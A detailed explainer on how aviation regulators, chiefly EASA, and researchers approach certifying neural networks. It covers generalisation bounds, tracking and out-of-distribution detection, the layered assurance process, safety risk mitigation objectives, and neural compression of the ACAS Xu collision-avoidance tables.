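The second row is why Cima and colleagues warn developers to control how often they compare models on the test set. If they compare enough models, one may do well by luck. The third row reflects the fact that neighbouring frames of a landing video are nearly identical, so a long recording contains far less information than the same number of independent frames would.

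In the last row, the developer has no separate test set and needs a bound that holds for whatever network the training produces. If N is the number of possible networks, the formula becomes

ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A million parameters of 8 bits each can have 2^8,000,000 different combinations of values. The resulting allowance of 5.3 is useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 28 billion images. Cima and colleagues cite research that obtains tighter bounds by compressing the network, but in this example even a hundredfold compression would leave the allowance at about 0.53.

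The bound covers only the average, so it can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. Suppose one landing image in a hundred shows dusk, and the network fails on 30% of those. This adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate, less than the allowance in the first row, yet the system would be dangerous to use at dusk. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring errors separately in different parts of the operating conditions, which requires enough test images for each part.

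Aviation's safety targets limit dangerous failures per flight hour, and a network's error on a single image is not necessarily a dangerous failure. The gap between the bound and the target might therefore close if the rest of the system can stop most of these errors from having any effect.

### Errors that persist over time

EASA and Daedalean examined this possibility in their second study, from July 2020 to May 2021. They used a different example, a camera system that detects other aircraft. Unlike existing collision-warning equipment, a camera doesn't need compatible equipment in the other aircraft. Conventional software divides each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network draws a box around any aircraft it finds in a tile and gives the aircraft type and a confidence value. A conventional tracker then links the boxes from one image to the next.

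Each image takes 54 tiles to cover, so if the network handled one full image a second, it would process about 194,000 tiles an hour. A false detection in one tile in 10,000 would then produce about 19 phantom aircraft an hour. To guard against this, the tracker shows a new detection to the pilot only after later detections confirm it. If the network briefly misses an aircraft that the tracker is already following, the tracker can extrapolate the aircraft's position from its earlier movement.

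The benefit of this filtering depends on how errors in successive images are related. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 25. The average error rate is 5% in both cases, but the tracker provides almost no protection in the second.

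Cima and colleagues expect both isolated and lasting errors. Isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might be enough to correct, should be roughly independent. Lasting errors occur when the aircraft enters conditions that the training data barely cover, or in which detection is inherently harder, and they continue as long as those conditions do. Cima and colleagues link the lasting errors to epistemic uncertainty and advise developers to reduce that uncertainty as far as possible.

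Filters also generally assume that errors average out to zero. If a network always places the runway two metres too far left, the filter will produce a steady position that is two metres wrong. The generalisation bound cannot rule this out, because the limit it sets on the size of the average error is always above zero. Cima and colleagues suggest testing for such systematic errors and correcting the training data. Where that fails, the developer should identify the conditions that cause the errors and handle them another way.

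Developers also need to check the network's confidence values. If the values are accurate, about 70% of detections with 70% confidence should be correct. Modern networks often produce inaccurate values, so a tracker that used them without correction would give some detections too much weight. Developers can adjust the values after training, but the adjustment works only for images like those they used to make it.

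### Detecting unfamiliar images

The filter analysis and the bound hold only if the images in flight come from the same population as the test images. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to warn when they do not. Detection is difficult because one image tile contains 786,432 numbers, and many statistical tests work badly with so many at once.

Developers therefore reduce the image to a few measurements. Some describe the flight, such as altitude and time of day, and others describe the picture, such as brightness and contrast. An abnormal measurement means the input is abnormal, but normal measurements do not prove that the input is normal. Cima and colleagues add that brightening a dark image can hide missing detail, because the corrected picture passes the brightness check but may still lack that detail. They recommend measuring parts of the image separately, since a black helicopter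 may be invisible against a dark hillside even when the picture as a whole is clear.

Learned detectors can capture more. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. However, engineers find it harder to say what counts as normal for such a detector.

A simplified calculation shows how the parts combine. Let q be the probability that an encounter with another aircraft involves unfamiliar images, u the probability that the detector fails to notice, and p the probability that errors on familiar images get past the tracker. If every unnoticed unfamiliar case leads to a failure, the total probability of failure is at most

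q × u + p

With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for q, 1 in 10 for u and 1 in 8,000 for p, the total is about 1 in 4,400 per encounter. Cima and colleagues ask developers to quantify how often unfamiliar data will escape the detector, which requires a value for u. A developer can estimate u for chosen kinds of unfamiliar image, but cannot know whether those resemble the ones that will occur in service, and cannot measure q for conditions that nobody has thought of.

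The published study does not give its own combined figure. The public version leaves out the analysis of the tracker, the fault trees (diagrams that show how smaller faults combine into a dangerous failure) and the assurance levels for confidentiality. Outsiders can follow the method but cannot check whether it reaches an aviation target.

### How much a warning is worth

The public version does include Cima and colleagues' severity ratings for the traffic detector's failures, both when it advises a pilot and when it supplies data to a fully autonomous aircraft. A conflict here means that another aircraft is on a collision course.

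| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| System stops working and reports it, no conflict | Minor | Minor |
| System stops working and reports it, conflict | Minor | Hazardous |
| System stops working without reporting it, no conflict | Major | Hazardous |
| System stops working without reporting it, conflict | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output that someone or something detects | Minor | Hazardous |
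| Wrong output that goes unnoticed | Major, or Hazardous in a conflict | Catastrophic |

A monitor can turn an unreported failure into a reported one, and how much this lowers the severity depends on what can respond to the report. When the system advises a pilot and there is a traffic conflict, reporting the failure lowers the severity from Hazardous to Minor, because the pilot can look out of the window. In an autonomous aircraft, it lowers the severity only from Catastrophic to Hazardous, because the analysis assumes that no other system will avoid the traffic.

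The study's ratings for pilots assume that crews will stay as alert to traffic as they would without the system. This assumption is explicit, but the study does not test it. If pilots come to rely on the display and look outside less, a silent failure becomes more dangerous than the table suggests. A more reliable system could make this worse, because pilots would have fewer reminders that it can fail.

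### The case against relying on monitors

EASA's 2020 roadmap included monitoring with a traditional backup as a means of mitigating risk. A year later, the second study, whose authors include six EASA staff, argued that monitors and fallbacks cannot generally replace assurance of the monitored system. It was responding mainly to ASTM's 2017 standard practice, which EASA does not recognise as an acceptable means of compliance.

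Cima and colleagues discuss an experimental taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centreline of the runway. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, or if the network's output differs greatly from that of a conventional vision program. The fallback is simple, since the aircraft only has to brake. But a stationary aircraft on a runway may be in danger, and it disrupts other traffic.

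They also question whether a monitor for perception can be simpler than the system it checks, a doubt that Fenn and colleagues later developed. If it cannot, they think engineers would do better to put the extra complexity into the system itself. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that failures are noticed. If a traffic detector failed every ten minutes and its monitor correctly shut it down each time, the detector would still be useless to the pilot.

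They conclude that the network, the filter and the out-of-distribution detector together need a high assurance level, and that adding a protective layer around them cannot lower that requirement. Daedalean had a commercial interest in this view, because it was developing such networks and methods for assuring them, but the argument does not depend on that interest. The argument is weaker for functions that simple instruments can check, such as avoiding the ground, and it does not rule out using a monitor in addition to learning assurance, as EASA's fourth block does.

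### Flight tests with the FAA

For the Florida flights with the FAA, a Cessna 182 carried the camera, and the team flew both standard landings and robustness tests. According to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, the system detected a runway from almost 5 kilometres away, even though that runway was not in its training set. This is direct evidence that the network had learned something more general than the appearance of particular airports, although it comes from a single runway.

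Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches in their summary, but their appendix plots twenty, eleven from one flight and nine from the other. Even if all eighteen had been flawless, the failure rate could still be as high as 15% per approach at 95% confidence. Durand and colleagues' illustrative limit for failing to detect a runway was 1 in 10,000 approaches. Showing by flight testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

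The team therefore relied on analysis for the rest of the case. They compared the network's raw estimates with two filtered versions on randomly generated approaches, measured how long its errors stayed correlated, and reported examples that the out-of-distribution detector missed. They also built fault trees for two failures that occur without warning, the loss of guidance and the display of wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their safety analysis as limited in scope but think it contains all the elements a complete assessment would need.

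### Unfinished work

Neither CoDANN study covered retraining a network after certification. This gap is important because retraining is the obvious remedy when a system meets conditions that its data did not cover. The simplest form of the bound applies only to the network that the developer tested. Retraining changes the parameters, so the developer must test again with independent data, which excludes any images that guided the retraining. The studies also dealt only with networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in flight, and did not settle how far EASA should reduce its demands for less critical uses.

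Cima and colleagues also ruled out using a protective layer to lower the assurance level of the network, filter and detector, but suggested that future work might find other ways to give developers credit for one in the safety assessment. Until then, a developer could describe the protection a monitor gave but had no agreed way to say how much missing evidence it replaced.

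## Dividing a machine-learning system into verifiable parts, 2021 to 2024

Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters to written requirements, but most of the system around the network is ordinary software and hardware, to which the usual methods still apply. EASA's technical guidance begins by separating the network from the rest of the system. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (December 2021) set out the approach for systems that assist a human. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) extended it to human-AI teaming and added material on reusing trained models. Both documents preview what EASA is likely to ask of a company seeking approval, but neither is binding.

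In partnership with EASA, Boeing has been researching a system that taxis an aircraft by itself. It receives its clearance by radio, plans a route and steers the aircraft, while the crew watches and can override it. A laser scanner detects obstacles, and Boeing plans to add cameras to classify them. The example below is a simplified, invented version in which a camera and a neural network find the obstacles.

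### Four layers

| Layer | In the taxiing example | What the developer defines or shows |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole automatic taxiing function | Users and their tasks, operating conditions, AI level, hazards |
| Subsystem | Obstacle detection, next to conventional subsystems for routing and braking | Its share of the functions and safety requirements |
| Machine-learning constituent | Image preparation, the neural network and a tracker | Performance, operational design domain, data quality, interfaces, monitoring |
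| Model | The neural network | Accuracy, generalisation, stability, robustness |

The developer works from the top down, breaking "taxi safely to the gate" into smaller functions until each belongs to a single piece of software or hardware. The developer can tell which pieces need machine learning only after this breakdown. EASA groups each machine-learning piece with the conventional processing immediately before and after it, and calls the group a constituent, a term that the draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 also defines. The grouping makes sense because the network's output means little without that processing. For example, the network may draw a box around an obstacle in a darkened, rescaled image, but conventional software has to convert that box into a position 60 metres ahead.

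EASA assigns an AI level to the whole system, because classifying each small function separately could give a high level to a function that no human was ever supposed to supervise. If several levels apply, EASA takes the highest. The Boeing case study in the same document uses a looser rule. Boeing's system reads clearances back to ground control without asking the pilot, which is a feature of Level 2B, but the case study classifies the system as 2A because it matches that level in every other respect.

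Assurance levels depend on where the developer draws the constituent's boundary. In conventional practice, a designer who splits a critical function between independent items can sometimes develop one of them less rigorously. EASA does not yet allow this inside a constituent, although two separate constituents may have different levels. A constituent may not contain any Level A or B item, so a conventional monitor that needs Level B must be outside it.

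### From operating conditions to data

The system's operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole product must work. Aviation engineers have always recorded such conditions, but not in enough detail to choose training images. The operational design domain restates them for the constituent. For the taxiing example, parts of the two lists might look like this.

| Condition | Operational domain of the system | Operational design domain of the constituent |
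|---|---|---|
| Taxi speed | Up to 30 knots | Up to 30 knots |
| Weather | Dry, rain or light snow | Dry or rain |
| Light | Day or night | Day, or night where the taxiway is lit |
| Distance to obstacle | 5 to 80 m | 5 to 120 m |
| Image blur and contrast | Not listed | Measured limits |

The constituent's range can be narrower than the system's, as it is for weather. It is occasionally wider, because training on distant obstacles may improve detection of nearer ones. One condition can depend on another, as light does here. Some conditions, such as blur from vibration, affect only the camera.

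Light snow is on the list of conditions the system must work in, but not on the list the network is designed for. EASA expects the constituent to keep delivering its function there in some other way, perhaps by using a laser scanner. Heavy snow is on neither list, and in it the system cannot do its job and must alert the crew and remain safe. Both responses depend on detecting that the aircraft has left the domain. Boeing makes the pilots responsible for judging whether the expected conditions suit automatic taxiing. Pilots can see snow, but they cannot tell when vibration has blurred the image beyond the network's limit, so the constituent must check that itself.

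Machine learning breaks the traceability from requirements to code, and the operational design domain partly replaces it. A reviewer can follow an operating condition to a parameter of the domain, then to the images that cover it and the test results on those images. The developer must also be able to trace every data set to its source and reproduce each operation on it. A reviewer should therefore be able to find out why, for example, the training set contains 4,000 images of baggage tractors at night.

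The chain still breaks at training, because good coverage shows that the training data included baggage tractors at night but not what the network learned from them. EASA relies on checks of how completely the developer has verified the data and model, supported by explainability methods, for confidence that unintended behaviour is absent.

Some requirements also arise during development and do not trace back to any system requirement. Suppose tests show that the network needs an obstacle to be at least 24 pixels high. With a camera that spreads 2,000 pixels over 60 degrees, an object one metre tall reaches that size at about 80 metres, which limits how soon the aircraft can react. EASA requires developers to pass all such derived requirements to the people doing the safety assessment.

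### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Requirements and design run down the left arm, and tests run up the right, each checking the design step opposite it. The diagram for the machine-learned part is a W because the developer builds the model twice, once on development computers and once on the aircraft's hardware, and verifies it each time. The conventional parts follow a V in parallel.

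The process starts with requirements for the constituent, which cover accuracy, reliability, security, data recording and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the learned component review the operational design domain, including its ranges and dependencies. They can add any condition they think of, but their review cannot prove that the list of conditions is complete.

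In the next stage, data management, the developer collects, labels and cleans the images, then divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models and a test set for the final checks. Reviewers look at the accuracy of the labels, the coverage of the domain and whether the images occur in realistic proportions. They still rely largely on expert judgement to decide whether the data are complete. In safety-related applications, no data point in the test set may also appear in the other two. Under that rule alone, nearly identical consecutive video frames could still be split between training and testing, so a careful developer would separate the sets by airport or by day.

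Before training, the developer records the type of model, the measure of error that training will reduce and the expected performance. The developer must also give a bound on generalisation. EASA accepts a bound derived from testing, though this requires a larger test set. After training, the developer checks the validation results and whether the training process is reproducible. The model must then stay fixed, because EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service. None of these steps explains why training produced these particular parameters.

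The developer then uses the test set to check the trained model's overall performance, the stability of its output under ordinary variations such as sensor noise, and its robustness in adverse conditions such as fog. Mathematical proofs can help, but current ones mostly cover small regions around particular inputs.

For the rest of the domain, the main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of parameter values. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. Eight parameters, each split into five ranges, give 390,625 boxes. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a box is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent images without a failure, or 117 million for all the boxes. The agency asks instead for performance results across all pairs of parameters. Each image counts towards all 28 pairs, so 7,500 well-chosen images would give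 300 for every combination of ranges within each pair.

This makes testing practical, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as wet ground, low sun and a tight turn. On average, only 60 of the 7,500 images would combine any three given ranges, and a developer who saw no failures in those 60 could not rule out an error rate of 4%. A developer who finds and corrects a weakness may need a new independent test set.

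To implement the model on the aircraft, the developer removes everything used only for training, converts the rest into a suitable format and turns it into software or hardware. The developer must repeat the earlier verification after any change that alters the model's behaviour, such as deleting parameters to save memory. Existing standards cover most of the resulting software and electronics, but they do not fully cover graphics processors, whose internal operations can interfere with one another in complex ways and may not follow a predictable sequence. EASA says graphics processors need their own guidance.

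The implemented model must then pass many of the same checks, including the same test set. The developer sets a tolerance for differences from the trained model and explains any difference in performance. If the system reports obstacles only at 50% confidence or higher, a rounding change that lowers its confidence from 50.1% to 49.9% is enough to make it miss one. The two models may also agree on every test image but disagree on other images.

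Integration needs at least two test environments. In one, the constituent runs on its target hardware, and in the other it runs inside its subsystem with the real sensors and representative connections to the other subsystems. Verification in the complete system uses conventional methods. A separate review checks that earlier verification was complete and reassesses whether the operational design domain was right. Neither required environment includes an aircraft taxiing at a busy airport, so system-level tests must find any problem that appears only there.

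### The MLEAP experiments

For many of these steps, the guidance sets a goal without an established way to reach it. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues tried out possible methods in a two-year project known as MLEAP, and summarised their results in *Machine Learning Application Approval*, published in May 2024. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme paid for the project, and EASA managed it on behalf of the European Commission. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks mathematically.

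The team usually tried each method on a small practice data set before moving to three aviation applications. The first transcribed air traffic controllers' spoken instructions and was meant to get no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise, fast speech, and French and Chinese accents. The second was designed to find dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones in which neural networks replace lookup tables.

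Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate any single factor, as an ideal method would. The methods gave useful results for tables of numbers and for images only when an expert interpreted them, and they gave no useful results for speech. A developer working with controllers' spoken instructions would therefore have little help from tested methods in showing that the data cover the domain. Even for images, the evidence is still an expert's argument based on several indirect measurements.

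They also found that completeness and representativeness conflict. A developer has to include extra examples of rare conditions for the model to learn them, but the data no longer match the proportions in service. Suppose fog makes up 20% of the test images but only 1% of taxiing time, and the network fails on 10% of foggy images and 0.5% of the rest. The error rate would be 2.4% on the test set but about 0.6% in service. The developer can correct for this only if they know how often fog occurs. At an airport with fog 5% of the time, the rate would be almost 1%.

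For moderately sized networks in the aviation applications, the generalisation bounds were precise enough to support confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but for deep networks they were inconclusive. Some of the measures that researchers use in such bounds became worse as generalisation improved. The small networks of ACAS Xu can therefore support a stronger claim about generalisation than the larger networks that usually process camera images, and the inputs to those larger networks are also the hardest to describe. The team also tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in ACAS Xu, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

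Belkacem and colleagues also question what a figure such as 95% accuracy means if we don't know how the errors are distributed. An inspection system that misses 5% of damage may be acceptable if it misses only shallow dents that another inspection will find, but not if it misses most lightning strikes on one type of surface. The usual machine-learning scores do not distinguish these cases, so the team recommends adding measures taken from the application.

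The project compared three approaches to assessing stability and robustness. Statistical testing suits most of the properties EASA asks about, but it covers only a sample of the vast number of possible inputs. Formal methods give stronger guarantees, but for large models these generally hold only over small regions of the input space. Field trials and expert assessment are practical but give less confidence, and the team suggests them for less critical uses. After experiments on the aviation applications and others from space, cars and healthcare, the team concluded that developers can apply EASA's requirements if they combine the approaches. Numalis has a commercial interest in formal methods, but the team openly acknowledges their limits.

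### Why verified parts may not make a verified whole

MLEAP tested ways of producing evidence about a model and its data. Certification also requires using evidence about the parts to support a claim about the aircraft. Conventional engineering faces the same problem and relies on precise interfaces that define what each component must do for the others. If every component meets those requirements, the whole system should work, but the requirements are harder to write down for machine learning.

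Two parts of a system can each meet their requirements and still fail together. For example, a network detects a one-metre obstacle 80 metres ahead of an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. If the tracker takes one second to confirm the obstacle and the brakes then slow the aircraft at 2 m/s², the aircraft stops in 75 metres, short of the obstacle. On a wet taxiway, where the brakes manage only 1.5 m/s², it needs 95 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the network still meets its requirement and the brakes may meet theirs for wet surfaces.

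Ordinary systems engineering should catch this case, because someone can compare the two numbers. The case is less obvious because the 24-pixel limit appears only after training and must then be passed to the engineers responsible for braking. The rule on derived requirements is meant to ensure that this happens.

Redundant parts can also give less protection than separate tests suggest. Suppose a camera network and a laser-scanner network each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same vehicle once in a million encounters. If one in ten of the camera's misses coincides with a miss by the scanner, perhaps because both struggle in heavy spray, both miss the same vehicle once in 10,000 encounters. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases. EASA therefore asks developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated,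 which requires testing them together on the same encounters. Even at the higher rate, a joint test of 1,000 encounters would probably show no shared miss.

Inputs can also change between one part and the next. The EASA guidance warns that using different cameras for development and operation can introduce bias. An engineer might treat a replacement camera as equivalent because it meets every conventional specification for resolution and sensitivity. But if it sharpens edges slightly differently, the network will receive images unlike those in its training set. A useful interface specification would have to describe every image feature that affects the network, and nobody knows all of those features.

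The system's own actions can also create unfamiliar inputs. If the training images come from aircraft that pilots steered along the centreline, most vehicles in them appear from a limited range of angles. An automatic system that steers around obstacles will record vehicles from other angles, and its detections then influence where it steers next. The developer can collect new images during automatic taxiing, but retraining the network on them changes its detections, which changes the aircraft's path and the images it records.

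Boeing is using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which addresses the whole system more directly. It represents the pilots, ground control, software and aircraft as feedback loops. Engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in certain circumstances, such as a command to brake that comes too late, and work out what could cause them. The method can reveal interactions that reviewing each component separately would miss, but it depends on the analysts' imagination and does not give a failure probability.

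Reachability analysis, which Belkacem and colleagues describe as a formal method, calculates every state that a system could reach as the model acts on it step by step. If none of these states is dangerous, the resulting safety proof covers both the model and the machine. This is practical when the model receives a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. If the model received camera images instead, the analysis would also need a mathematical description of everything that might appear in them from each position.

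Both methods still take the operational design domain as given, and moving the taxiing system to a second airport could expose a gap in it. Before a developer reuses a trained model, the EASA guidance requires an impact assessment that includes comparing the old and new domains. If the second airport uses a low, flat baggage tractor that appears in none of the training images, the comparison would miss it, because the domain does not list vehicle shape. Buying a trained model adds to the problem, because the developer may have to rely on the supplier's documents for evidence about the original training.

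Monitoring in service can help find such gaps. Before approval, the developer must decide what data to record, which measures will show whether the design assumptions still hold, and what thresholds should prompt an investigation. The data must include more than the network's own output, because a network that misses a tractor reports an empty taxiway. Daedalean's landing system records the output of different sensors for comparison, and a taxiing system could also record each time the crew takes over. These records can reveal the gap only after an aircraft has encountered a tractor. During that first encounter, the aircraft's safety depends on the crew or another protection that does not share the network's gap.

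## When the evidence falls short, 2021 to 2024

EASA's March 2024 guidance has two objectives for safety risk mitigation (SRM), which address gaps in the evidence about a learned function. Under SRM-01, the developer must judge before approval whether that evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the developer must add a separate protective layer under SRM-02. The two objectives and their explanation take up about two of the document's 283 pages.

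### Judging the evidence

EASA includes this building block because fully meeting the learning assurance and explainability objectives may be impractical for some applications, and a partly met objective can leave a residual risk. Machine learning is also new to aviation, so EASA wants precautions in place until the industry has experience of it in service.

The two reasons conflict when a developer has met every objective. The system would still be new, which is a reason to add protection. But EASA also writes that the block is "solely meant to address a partial coverage" of the explainability and learning assurance objectives, which suggests the developer could leave it out.

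EASA lists five considerations for deciding whether protection is necessary, and how much:

- how fully the developer has met the explainability objectives;
- how fully the developer has met the learning assurance objectives;
- any relevant experience in service;
- the AI level, because higher levels are more likely to need protection;
- the criticality of the machine-learning constituent, because critical functions are more likely to need it.

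EASA attaches no scores or thresholds to these considerations, so two engineers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. It does tell developers to look again at any qualitative analysis. For the automatic taxiing system described earlier, that would include the experts' judgement that the training images are complete.

Service experience seems the most objective of the five, but it builds up slowly. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours in a year and the function never fails dangerously, the operator can say with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than about once in 100,000 hours. To show a rate below once in 10 million hours, where the permitted range for Hazardous conditions begins, the fleet would have to fly for a century without such a failure. If the network were retrained, it would also be unclear how much of that experience still applied.

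The AI level determines whether a person is there to catch a mistake. EASA's slides on the planned third issue of the guidance include a separate safety risk mitigation entry for Level 3B, where no human takes part in the operation.

The developer makes the SRM-01 decision once the activities for the other building blocks are defined, which may be well before those activities are finished. Deciding early is practical because a backup with its own sensor affects the aircraft's wiring, weight and power supply. But the developer then has to predict how good the evidence will be, and may have to reconsider if later tests go badly.

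### What the developer can add

EASA suggests two ways to meet SRM-02. The developer can monitor the constituent's output, passivate the system when the output looks wrong, and recover through a traditional backup. Where relevant, the developer can also let the user switch off the learned function. EASA mentions licensing an AI agent as a more distant possibility but does not list it as a way to meet SRM-02.

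EASA describes the block's aim as minimising the probability that the constituent produces unintended or unexplainable outputs, which does not quite match these means. A monitor leaves that probability unchanged, because the network still makes the same mistakes, but it reduces the chance that a mistake affects the aircraft.

EASA expects some monitoring whatever the developer decides under SRM-01. Its 2021 guidance included this under explainability. The system should check that its inputs stay within the conditions for which its performance is guaranteed and that its outputs stay within specified performance limits, and it should tell users about any deviation. A person then has to act, whereas a protective layer with a backup can act by itself.

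The off switch is a much weaker protection. EASA offers it because wrong outputs may distract the user, so it deals with errors the user has already noticed. For example, suppose a tool warns air traffic controllers when an arriving aircraft will probably abandon its landing and go around, which happens on 30 of every 10,000 approaches. If the tool predicts 80% of these cases and gives a false warning on 1% of the other approaches, the controller receives about 24 correct warnings and 100 false ones. A controller who finds this distracting can switch the tool off and work as before.

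Switching the tool off is safe only while the controller can still work without it. If an airport had used the tool's predictions to bring arrivals closer together, switching it off would remove information that the closer spacing depended on. The airport would also need a procedure for increasing the spacing.

EASA's examples from air traffic management include a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. A conventional estimate could back up such a model, but the seriousness of an error depends on what controllers do with the prediction. Organisations that supply data to air traffic services without controlling aircraft carry out a "safety support assessment" instead of a full safety assessment. Such a supplier may know how often its model is wrong but not how much harm an error could cause, and it would need to know both to judge the residual risk.

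The safety assessment must evaluate whichever means of protection the developer chooses. The developer may also have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the machine-learning constituent. For example, a backup that used the same darkened camera image as the network could fail at the same time.

### What protection cannot replace

EASA allows a protective layer to make up only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, not for gaps in the trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety assessment, information security and ethics.

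The reason is clearest for the safety assessment, which engineers use to work out how severe a failure would be and whether the protection is good enough. If the assessment is incomplete, they cannot know whether the added layer has solved the problem. Information security is different because an attacker can look for inputs that deceive both the network and its monitor, so a monitor that works well against accidental errors may offer little protection against attacks. Some ethical failures happen outside the aircraft's operation. If a developer trained a speech model on recordings it had no right to use, a conventional backup would not fix that.

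The word "solely" also seems to exclude most of the human factors objectives. Under the 2024 guidance, a developer must design the system to diagnose its own failures, alert the user to them and propose a response, such as a backup or a manual procedure. These requirements matter more when there is a protective layer, because the crew need to know that the backup has taken over and what it can't do.

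### Changes between editions

The published means changed most between the 2020 roadmap and the first technical guidance in 2021.

| | Roadmap, 2020 | Level 1 guidance, 2021 | Draft for Levels 1 and 2, 2023 | Final guidance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in command or in the loop | Yes | No | No | No |
| Output monitor with passivation and traditional backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned part enclosed in rule-based software | Yes | No | No | No |
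| Independent AI agent as monitor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Licensing an AI | Long term | Long term | Long term | Long term |
| User can switch the function off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May not cover gaps in the trustworthiness analysis | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2020, EASA wrote of supervising the application. From 2021, it asked for a dedicated layer of protection and limited the gaps that the layer could cover. EASA does not explain in the section why it removed three of the means. One reason may be that an independent AI agent would itself have needed learning assurance. Developers can still propose the removed means, because EASA introduces its list with "among others".

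In the 2023 draft, EASA extended the guidance from Level 1 to Level 2. The document grew from 174 pages to 240, and then to 283 in the final version, but the objectives and means for safety risk mitigation stayed almost the same. EASA told developers that a higher AI level made protection more likely to be necessary, but it offered no new kind of protection.

### Neural networks in place of a collision-avoidance table

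A developer can rarely find all of a network's errors before it flies, though collision avoidance is a partial exception. ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, stores its decisions in lookup tables. For each combination of the other aircraft's position, direction and speed, the tables score five instructions: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. The system picks the best instruction once a second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACAS Xu needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and that the latest version of one flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

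Neural networks can approximate the tables using much less storage, but not perfectly. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters, whereas most earlier research had checked isolated outputs. They worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them, and found cases in which an early neural version failed to prevent a collision.

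Damour and colleagues' design, described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), keeps part of the original table as a backup.

1. The developers train the networks on the tables.
2. They divide the possible situations into boxes. The corners of each box are neighbouring entries in the table.
3. Verification software tries to prove that, everywhere in a box, the networks give only instructions that the table gives at one of the corners. A fast program settles most boxes, and slower ones examine those it leaves undecided.
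4. The developers store every box for which the proof fails, together with the table's entries.
5. In flight, a check module looks up the current situation. If it falls in a stored box, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the networks.

The team tested the method on a reduced problem of 304,000 boxes, with fixed speeds and aircraft already at similar heights. The slower programs needed 48 to 63 hours. The full problem has about 37 million boxes, but the team argued that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case.

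For SRM-01, most of the five considerations favour protection. The networks have no service record, nobody can trace their parameters to requirements, and a wrong instruction could turn the aircraft towards the other one. The AI level is lower if a pilot decides whether to follow the advice than if a drone follows it automatically.

SRM-02 uses the stored part of the table as the backup. Unlike the check EASA describes, its check module examines only the situation, not the networks' output. This is possible because the developers have already identified where the networks may fail. The check would not detect a memory fault that changed the networks' parameters in flight, so the aircraft would need another safeguard against hardware faults.

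Published accounts differ on the memory saved. Christensen and colleagues report results for two of the team's best designs. One agreed with the table in 95.4% of cases, with 122 megabytes of networks and a stored extract of 162 kilobytes. The other agreed in 95.8% of cases, with 218 megabytes of networks and a stored extract of 39 kilobytes. Pagetti (2023), one of the original team, reports that using networks cut the memory needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. A quick calculation supports her figure for the smaller design. If each of the 45 networks has six layers of 50 nodes, they hold about 600,000 parameters in total, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

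### Checking every point in the table

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built and published two complete systems of this type. They used simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every point in the table and stored each wrong answer, instead of proving something about each box. Sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), which are slightly larger than megabytes.

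| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points left to the table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of instructions, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

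Both systems take far less memory than the 4 gigabytes of the full ACAS X, but the full ACAS X has many more points. A fairer comparison is with the plain list in the last row of the table, which would give the same instructions at the same points and take up less memory than either system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the larger system to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. They also warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger than theirs. Their results show that the method can correct every known error, but not yet how much memory it would save in a certified product.

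The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points. The turning system uses 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded bearing can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, an error that large puts the other aircraft almost 800 feet to the side of its true position. Damour and colleagues' method avoids this weakness because its proofs cover everything inside a box.

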